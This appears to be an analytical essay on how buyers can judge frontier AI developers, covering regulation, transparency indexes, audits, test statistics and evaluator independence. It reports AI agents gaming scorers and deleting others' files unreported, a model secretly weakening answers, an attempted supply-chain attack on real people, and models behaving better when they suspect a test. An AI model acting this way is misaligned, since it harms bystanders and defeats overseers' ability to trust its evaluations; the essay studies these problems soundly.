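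Most large developers meet the Act's requirements through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply, while others must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models, but they publish a summary only where managing the risks requires one. A ministry in Kenya or a bank in Brazil therefore gets little direct information and can only infer that a European official has seen more.

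OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is a single document covering models that fall under the California law or the European one, and it defines "systemic" risk to include what both laws cover. Its release therefore shows that OpenAI is responding to the law, as any large developer selling in both places would have to.

Both laws are too new for anyone to estimate *p* from experience. Congress seems unlikely to weaken California's law soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If those auditors can examine what a company does as well as what it writes, *p* could rise a good deal.

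Even if it were perfectly enforced, SB 53 would leave out much of what buyers care about. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not require developers to give notice before changing a model, and it does not guarantee foreign customers continued access.

A contract can cover some of these, and offering one can signal that a developer is careful. Suppose a developer promises each customer 200 if it changes the model without notice. A careless developer that expects to break the promise 60% of the time would pay 120 on average, while a careful one that breaks it 5% of the time would pay 10. If *B* is 100, only the careful developer would make the promise. The customer also has a strong incentive to look for a breach, which a distant regulator may lack.

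### What the two main indexes measure

Few buyers will read every framework and system card, so two groups of researchers do it for them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, data and business. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton ask each company for a report. For six companies in the December 2025 edition, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers collected the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

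The thirteen companies averaged 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder. But companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, tied for last with 14.

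Company scores range from 14 to 95, which does not fit the first version of the example. If disclosure were nearly free and brought in customers, every company should score well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the website, notes that the five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. It suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly concludes that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

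One result does fit the idea that buyers reward disclosure. The four companies that sell only to other businesses were considerably more open than the other nine, and averaged about five times as many points on questions about how they built their models. Perhaps business customers ask for this information and consumers don't. But four companies is a small group, and a firm that sells to businesses may have less to hide about its training data.

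The results are discouraging for buyers of closed models. The five open-weight developers in the index outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every area. Google and OpenAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. But opening the weights doesn't guarantee disclosure, since the open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26.

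The other index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), concentrates on safety. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They used public documents and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, Meta (1.32) a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

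The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, which is useful context for its grades. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which is probably not what most buyers worry about. The scores also do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

The reviewers' most important finding for the theory is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. According to one comment in the report, this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as evidence that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

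California's SB 53 does not stop a company from withdrawing a safety pledge. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but then it only has to follow the new version. A pledge is therefore evidence only of the company's current intentions, which is not enough for a buyer signing a three-year contract.

### Whether disclosure tracks behaviour

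If companies that disclose more also behave better, a buyer could use the documents as a rough guide without believing every line. Tests by Gray Swan, a startup that probes AI models for weaknesses, offer one way to check whether they do. In December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that it designs and runs itself. One test measures how often an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, cheats to complete an ordinary job.

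*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test with 25 scenarios across 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. Agents also cheated by tampering with the program that scored them.

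| Developer | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 | Share of runs with cheating, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% each; Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The companies' grades roughly matched how their models ranked on cheating. The seven models that cheated least all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades, and the model from the company with a failing grade came second to last. With only four companies, this match could be luck. Money could also explain both the grades and the cheating results, since a rich developer can afford a bigger policy team and better training.

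The Google row is a more serious problem for buyers who rely on a company's policies. A buyer who chose Google for its C and then picked Gemini 3.8 Flash would get an agent that cheated more often than Grok, whose developer got an F. Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Flash. Both models come from the same company, with the same institutions, so the buyer could not have learned from a document about the company that Flash cheated more. Anthropic's models also vary, with Opus 5 cheating more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

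The Stanford index is a worse guide. OpenAI finished in the bottom two of the six companies scored in every edition, but its model cheated least of the twenty that Gray Swan tested. xAI, however, did badly on both. The index measures what companies disclose about such things as training data, and there's no strong reason to expect a company that is secretive about data to have an agent that deletes other people's files.

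Gray Swan's figures are very uncertain because they come from 25 scenarios. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the gap between Anthropic's best models and OpenAI's is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

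The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A bank whose agent reads email from strangers might reasonably care more about this than about cheating. The bank would find a prompt injection test of the model it plans to use more useful than an average grade for the model's maker.

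In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren proposes US federal benchmarks for AI cybersecurity tools, so that customers can choose between models based on performance claims they can verify.

### Fable 5 and the price of candour

A company can also disclose a practice in a published document without telling users when it affects them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph that when the model detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as help building systems to train large models, it would deliberately give weaker answers without the user knowing. For restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology, Fable 5 instead passed the request to a less powerful model and told the user.

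Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman reported, but the users who objected were researchers and developers, including some who usually side with the company on safety. Within a day, Anthropic apologized and said it would visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give API customers a reason for each refusal. It kept the limits themselves. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the limits stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode America's lead in AI, for example by optimizing their own chips.

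Anthropic hid the limits because it wanted to release the model quickly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), its developer team explained that visible safeguards take time to build because they have to withstand people probing them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic now calls its decision "the wrong tradeoff".

The system card had some value, because outsiders learned of the limits from it. A careless or merely cautious developer would have left the paragraph out, and its customers might never have noticed three odd answers in ten thousand. By including it, Anthropic gave evidence that it reports unflattering facts about its models, and the disclosure brought it several days of bad press.

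That penalty is worrying because it discourages candor. In Spence's example, the signal is easier for the good worker to send than for the bad one. Here the candid developer was penalized for its disclosure, and a secretive one would not have been. If customers punish what companies admit and can't discover what they conceal, lawyers will start removing such paragraphs. Customers would do better to punish the conduct while giving some credit for the admission, though that is hard to do when they have just learned of the conduct.

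The episode also partly answers the earlier worry that buyers can't use long documents. Hardly any customers read the 319 pages, but a few specialists did, and their findings spread widely within hours. A procurement office can benefit from a system card it never reads, provided that motivated critics read it. They are more likely to read the card for a famous American model than for an obscure one, and more likely to look for limits on their own work than for terms that hurt a ministry abroad.

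Ferren expects the damage with foreign governments to last, arguing that allies will not adopt a model whose developer can silently throttle its performance. He says the throttling targeted users suspected of trying to copy the model, whereas the reports based on the system card say it applied more widely, to anyone asking for help with frontier AI development. Either way, Anthropic had shown that it could limit its model without telling users, and its apology amounts to a promise about how it will use that power.

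### Pauses and other costly actions

A developer can also signal by giving something up. OpenAI, for example, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in.

Monitoring under the August measures added about 20% to the computing needed during development, and customers could expect longer waits for new agents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI said it would not pass the monitoring costs directly to customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to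 more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that, under the new rules, an automated monitor must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must stop the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Whether a pause distinguishes careful developers from careless ones depends on what each gains from it. Suppose any developer that pauses loses time worth 120, and the good impression it makes is worth *B* = 100. A careful developer uses the time to fix faults that would otherwise have lost it 50. This reduces its net loss to 70, which is less than *B*, so it pauses. A careless developer fixes almost nothing and would lose nearly 120, so it doesn't pause. But if the pause were shorter and the lost time were worth only 40, the careless developer would pause too. A long or badly timed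 pause is therefore better evidence of care than a brief one.

What the developer would have done anyway also matters, because even a careless company might stop work after its models had broken into another firm, if only to avoid lawsuits. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, so they show that the company reacts to trouble. They are weaker evidence of whether it would stop because of a danger nobody had seen yet, which was the purpose of its pledge to pause. In July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticized OpenAI for weakening that pledge, but the company then paused twice within three months, so a buyer who relied on the written policy alone would have misjudged it.

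Sceptics think safety policies and disclosures are largely marketing. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how powerful it is. Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from the public in April, partly on the grounds that they were dangerous. It released one in June, with new safeguards, just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares. Safety restrictions can also hurt competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the hidden limits on Fable 5 greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

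In Spence's terms, the sceptics claim that warnings have a negative cost. If a warning attracts customers whether or not it is true, careless developers will issue as many warnings as careful ones, so buyers should ignore the warnings. This argument seems about right for bare warnings.

It is less convincing for pauses. Stopping a training run delays the product, and OpenAI had to tell customers that its own models had escaped a test and attacked another company, which is unlikely to attract buyers such as banks. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. This is only one person's opinion, but the break-in did happen, so OpenAI had a real problem to fix.

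The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain why some companies make little show of caution. If appearing cautious were cheap and profitable, xAI could do it too, yet it has a failing grade for safety and the joint-lowest score for transparency. A sceptic could answer that xAI is after different customers. Even then, caution would appeal to some buyers more than others, and a developer hoping to sell to hospitals would need to know how much it matters to them.

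Buyers need to know whether a pause happened, how much work stopped and what changed before it resumed. They don't need to settle the company's motive, since a company can pause for good reasons and still enjoy the publicity. Customers can't watch a training run stop, so OpenAI could make its next pause much more convincing by letting someone independent confirm the details.

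## Whether outsiders can check a model they cannot inspect

Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot will write a phishing email by asking it to, but outsiders need a developer's records to confirm that the developer stopped a training run. What outsiders can check therefore depends on what the developer lets them see and, increasingly, on whether the model behaves the same way when it detects signs of a test.

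*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urged AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely. It pointed out that airline passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety. Its first recommendation was a task force to work out how to conduct and fund outside audits of AI. The report conceded that nobody can verify every important claim.

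### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by how much the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sends questions to a model and reads the answers, as any customer can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls such access the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about the system itself. An auditor can easily repeat the questions and doesn't need to know how the model works.

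Outsiders can prove that a model has a fault by questioning it and checking its answers. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed. The tests also showed that safeguards had improved between model generations, with the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) rising from minutes to several hours.

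Proving that a model has no serious fault is much harder than finding one, because auditors find only the failures their questions provoke. Casper and colleagues add that a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors who can only query a model also can't study it separately from the filters around it. A bank may find that a service refuses to write fraudulent emails without learning whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request. If a filter blocked it, the developer could loosen that filter the following week.

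Some evaluators can also read a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a task. This text can show what the model was trying to do, but it can also mislead. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the attack was an honest mistake. The researchers found similar results in other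 companies' models.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, lets an auditor look for abilities that the developer has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, showing that the model had kept its ability to help with a crime. This matters to a buyer of a closed model if the developer sells fine-tuning to its customers, or if someone might steal the weights.

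An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how a tiny change to each part of the input would affect the output. Gradients can guide the search for a prompt that breaks the model, so the auditor relies less on guessing. Such searches often produce gibberish that a human tester would almost never try.

The auditor can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Casper and colleagues gave the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. A black-box auditor can only check whether the answers look even-handed, but one with the weights can train a classifier to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This is better evidence than many balanced answers, though Casper and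 colleagues acknowledged that analysing a large model thoroughly in this way was still an open problem.

A buyer can't learn from any of this who has read its data. To find out, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers code, training data, internal test results and other records. Records can show when a developer changed a system prompt, or whether it found a problem and released the model anyway. Preparing them for an outsider can also help, since Anthropic's staff discovered the fourth of its break-ins while gathering material for METR. But an auditor depends on the records being complete, and an inspection can't reveal decisions the company makes afterward.

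Developers object that auditors could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or analyze weights that stay on the developer's servers. Financial auditors already see confidential material under contracts that penalize leaks. An AI company's employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

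Most publicly known outside audits of closed models in early 2024 were black-box. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied six developers and described them as gatekeepers that could favour research suited to their own priorities and suspend the accounts of researchers who tested for faults. The leading developers gave no access to training data.

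Evaluators have since gained much more access. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Most buyers can still only ask a model questions and read its answers, so it helps to know how strong the evidence from a good test result is. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 tests without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A bank that runs 300 tests and sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

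For any large number of tests, *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*. We can derive it by setting the chance of a clean run to 5%, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking natural logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. That may be tolerable if a failure is a clumsy sentence, but it isn't if the model can send payments. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, the bank would need three million clean tests. If one of its 300 tests had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would have risen from 1% to about 1.6%.

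The tests also have to be independent, so asking the same question 300 times doesn't count as 300 tests. Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios, each run several times. If a model always did the same thing in the same scenario, a perfect score would count as only 25 independent tests, and the true rate of cheating could still be as high as 12%.

More importantly, the tests must resemble the work. Results from 300 customer-service questions in English are of little use in predicting how a model will handle contracts in Swahili. Casper and colleagues state that no finite number of questions can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The assumption behind 3/*n* is that the model fails as often in use as in the tests.

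That assumption fails if the developer changes the model afterwards. The bank ran its 300 tests on the old version and hasn't tested the new one. The two versions are probably similar, but the bank can't know how similar. DeepSeek put ten releases behind one model name. A customer who ran 300 tests on each would have run 3,000 in total, and still couldn't have set a limit below 1% for any release.

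### When the model suspects a test

The assumption that audit results match a model's behavior in practice also fails if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* described this match as guaranteed and counted it as an advantage of black-box audits. That was a fair assumption for most software, but it no longer holds for frontier models.

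AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The model may not have acted on that suspicion, but in the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. Only 12 of the bank's 300 tests would then show how it normally behaves, and 12 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. If the model suspected every test, the bank could not learn how it normally behaves even from a million clean results.

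Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without the line and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

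If the same ratio held elsewhere, a model that failed 1% of the time in ordinary use would fail about 0.2% of the tests it recognized. It would then have a better than even chance of passing 300 such tests in a row, compared with a 5% chance for a model that failed as often in tests as in ordinary use.

Fable 5.2 also did best on a wider set of these temptations, cheating in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. At first peralice assumed that some of the runs marked as cheating were errors by the grading software, but found on a closer look that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring system. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and is mainly better at avoiding recognizable traps. A low cheating score can therefore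 come from better conduct or from better recognition of tests, and a buyer who sees only the score can't tell which.

Access to a model's internals helps investigators detect when the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for these suspicions. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

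No customer could have produced those figures just by asking the model questions. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody outside the company knows how far to discount the model's other test results.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing around it is real. Such reasoning can be wrong, as it was when Mythos 5 applied it to people who did exist. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens the evidence from a passed test much more than the evidence from a failed one.

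Buyers can avoid part of the problem by checking the model's real work. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* includes monitoring a model in use and investigating incidents in oversight, alongside auditing it before release. A bank could pick 300 finished jobs at random each month and have its staff check them carefully. The 3/*n* limit would apply to those jobs, and the model would have fewer signs that it was being tested. The staff would catch only failures they can recognize, and only after they have happened.

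### What METR's reviews found

Reviewers with access to internal documents can examine a developer's whole argument for why its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the company's argument into separate claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without the company knowing. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

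Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do that much damage, and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

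If the "low risk" verdict rests mainly on the model not being capable enough to be dangerous, it becomes less reassuring as models improve. It also covers only catastrophes, not concerns such as the confidentiality of a ministry's tax records.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI could speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A developer that assesses its own models has an obvious reason to place them just below such a threshold, and only someone with internal data could challenge that assessment.

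Reviewers with enough access can also test a company's defences. METR (2026) reported in June that a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic found weaknesses in the software it uses to monitor its AI agents.

The public could check less of the reasoning than METR could. In the assessment that accompanied its November review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Readers could therefore tell that important evidence was missing, but they had to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

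Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on evaluators' judgment in this way. Cotra, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, thinks companies' safety claims are far too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, so evaluators should spend less effort grading those claims and more producing concrete evidence. Outside scientists will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should be able to form their own view of the hard questions. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to tell a competent evaluator from one that is merely friendly to the company.

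Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Some secrecy seems unavoidable, and Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some things. But when the decisive evidence is secret, buyers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

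Reviews also arrive late. METR's two reviews, published in October and November, covered models that existed in July. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, four days after the second review, so a customer considering it that week could read METR's reviews only of its predecessors.

### Who the evaluators answer to

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun providing the employee-level access it promised in September, starting with a team from METR. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

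Сизов (2026) reported the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than the ones METR had for its two reviews.

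| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication, though it redacted nothing |
| Automated research review, November 5 | A private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced October 15 | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Redact certain categories, with no veto |

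Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, because the law puts them there. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably disqualify some of its staff from working on Anthropic.

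Buyers have reason to trust a clean report less when the evaluator fears losing access. For example, suppose half of all developers are careful, and an independent evaluator criticizes 60% of the careless ones and, by mistake, 10% of the careful ones. A developer with a clean report then has a 69% chance of being careful. If the evaluator drops half its criticisms for fear of losing access, that chance falls to 58%. A developer that the evaluator does criticize is 86% likely to be careless in both cases.

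In this example, depending on the company makes a reviewer's praise less credible but not its criticism. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate even though Anthropic could veto the review, so a buyer can take that criticism seriously. METR's agreement that risk was low deserves more caution. A veto also makes it hard to know whether a company has blocked other reviews, so the new terms are an improvement.

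Access doesn't guarantee a good review. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The six METR employees can't examine everything a company training several frontier models does, so they have to choose what to review, and a buyer abroad has no say in that choice.

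Money is another source of dependence. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants companies to disclose how much they pay reviewers and on what terms. Nguyen also proposes that developers pay through a separate nonprofit, which would prevent them from punishing a particular evaluator by cancelling its contract. Companies that lend experts to evaluators would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. Evaluators would also get a safe harbour protecting them from penalties for testing in good faith.

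Nguyen proposes a self-regulatory organization that would have the authority Gyges finds missing. Congress could put the Commerce Department in charge of it, working with the Treasury, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The organization would certify evaluators, enforce standards and respond to incidents. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one. The public would also have a formal process to judge, in place of the voluntary reviews that the White House now runs largely out of public view.

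Casper and colleagues note that American financial auditors must follow common standards set by an oversight board, and that federal law restricts their conflicts of interest. Similar rules for AI evaluators would make them more independent of AI companies, but not of the United States. A Brazilian or Indonesian official may well prefer an American body with legal powers to six outsiders invited to Anthropic's office, but could be uneasy to learn that American intelligence agencies helped oversee that body.

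### Tests that buyers run themselves

A foreign government could test models itself instead of choosing an evaluator. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed this in its advice to the Commerce Department on the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of chips, models and software abroad. IFP suggests that the packages include a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit", with easy-to-use testing software and hardware for running and fine-tuning the models. Officials in the importing country could then test for standard dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and check whether a model complies with their own laws.

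The toolkit would rely on confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a chip is processing it. A ministry could run a closed model on a machine in its own building without being able to read or copy the weights. IFP argues that hosting the model this way would help show that the version being tested is the one the country will use, which ordinary hosted access can't do. If the ministry kept its test questions secret, the developer couldn't train the model to answer them.

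Several countries could learn more by pooling their test results. If 20 governments each ran 300 different tests on the same version of a model and saw no failures, the combined 6,000 results would lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.05%, or 500 failures in a million uses. Tests written in Jakarta and Nairobi might also be harder for a model to recognize than benchmarks that have been on the internet for years. But the governments would have to test the same version and share their results, and each would need people who can write good tests.

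IFP openly aims to help American companies beat Chinese ones. It wants the toolkit to follow standards from the US government's AI testing centre, so that the United States would export its standards along with its technology. A buyer might reasonably hesitate to judge a supplier with a kit that the supplier's government designed. The buyer could reduce that problem by writing its own tests and publishing the results, good or bad. Developers may hesitate too, because storing a frontier model's weights abroad, even encrypted, creates another place from which they could be stolen.

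A country with a good toolkit could learn a lot about how a model performs and how easily its safeguards fail, but it couldn't test whether the service will still be available next year. IFP recommends that the programme favour cloud services run by American companies, and lists as one advantage that the provider can revoke a customer's access if necessary.

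## Whether a home government can undo the trust a developer has earned

In the spring of 2026, the US Commerce Department invited American companies to form teams that would sell AI to foreign governments and businesses. On June 12, while applications were still open, the department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. A foreign buyer could not have learned of the order beforehand from anything Anthropic had published about safety.

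### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the export programme by executive order in July 2025. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) says the programme aims to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. In practice, the adversary is China, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi.

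A company that wants the government's help must join a consortium offering a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware (including cloud services), data systems, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for particular fields such as health care or farming. Buyers don't have to take every layer. A consortium doesn't need a customer when it applies, because officials put the approved packages on a menu and present them to buyers abroad.

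Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, is American, but a package that falls short can still be accepted and one that passes can still be rejected. A model's owner must also be at least 51% American-owned and controlled, though an open-weight model meets this requirement if an American company deploys and supports it. Commerce won't approve any consortium that uses an open-weight model from a developer based in or controlled from a "country of concern", which rules out DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Officials can make an exception for a friendly country's own companies, but only for sales in that country. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, which could supply the models in a package for France.

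Applicants have to describe how they will protect privacy and security, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards they will meet. The International Trade Administration doesn't ask for a safety framework, a system card, test results for the model or an outside evaluation. The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* list the grounds for rejecting a package as breaches of programme rules, a poor fit with the policy's goals, national security and cybersecurity. Officials may weigh "other risk-mitigation considerations" under national security, so they could ask about a model's behaviour. But thorough testing of its model gives a consortium no stated advantage.

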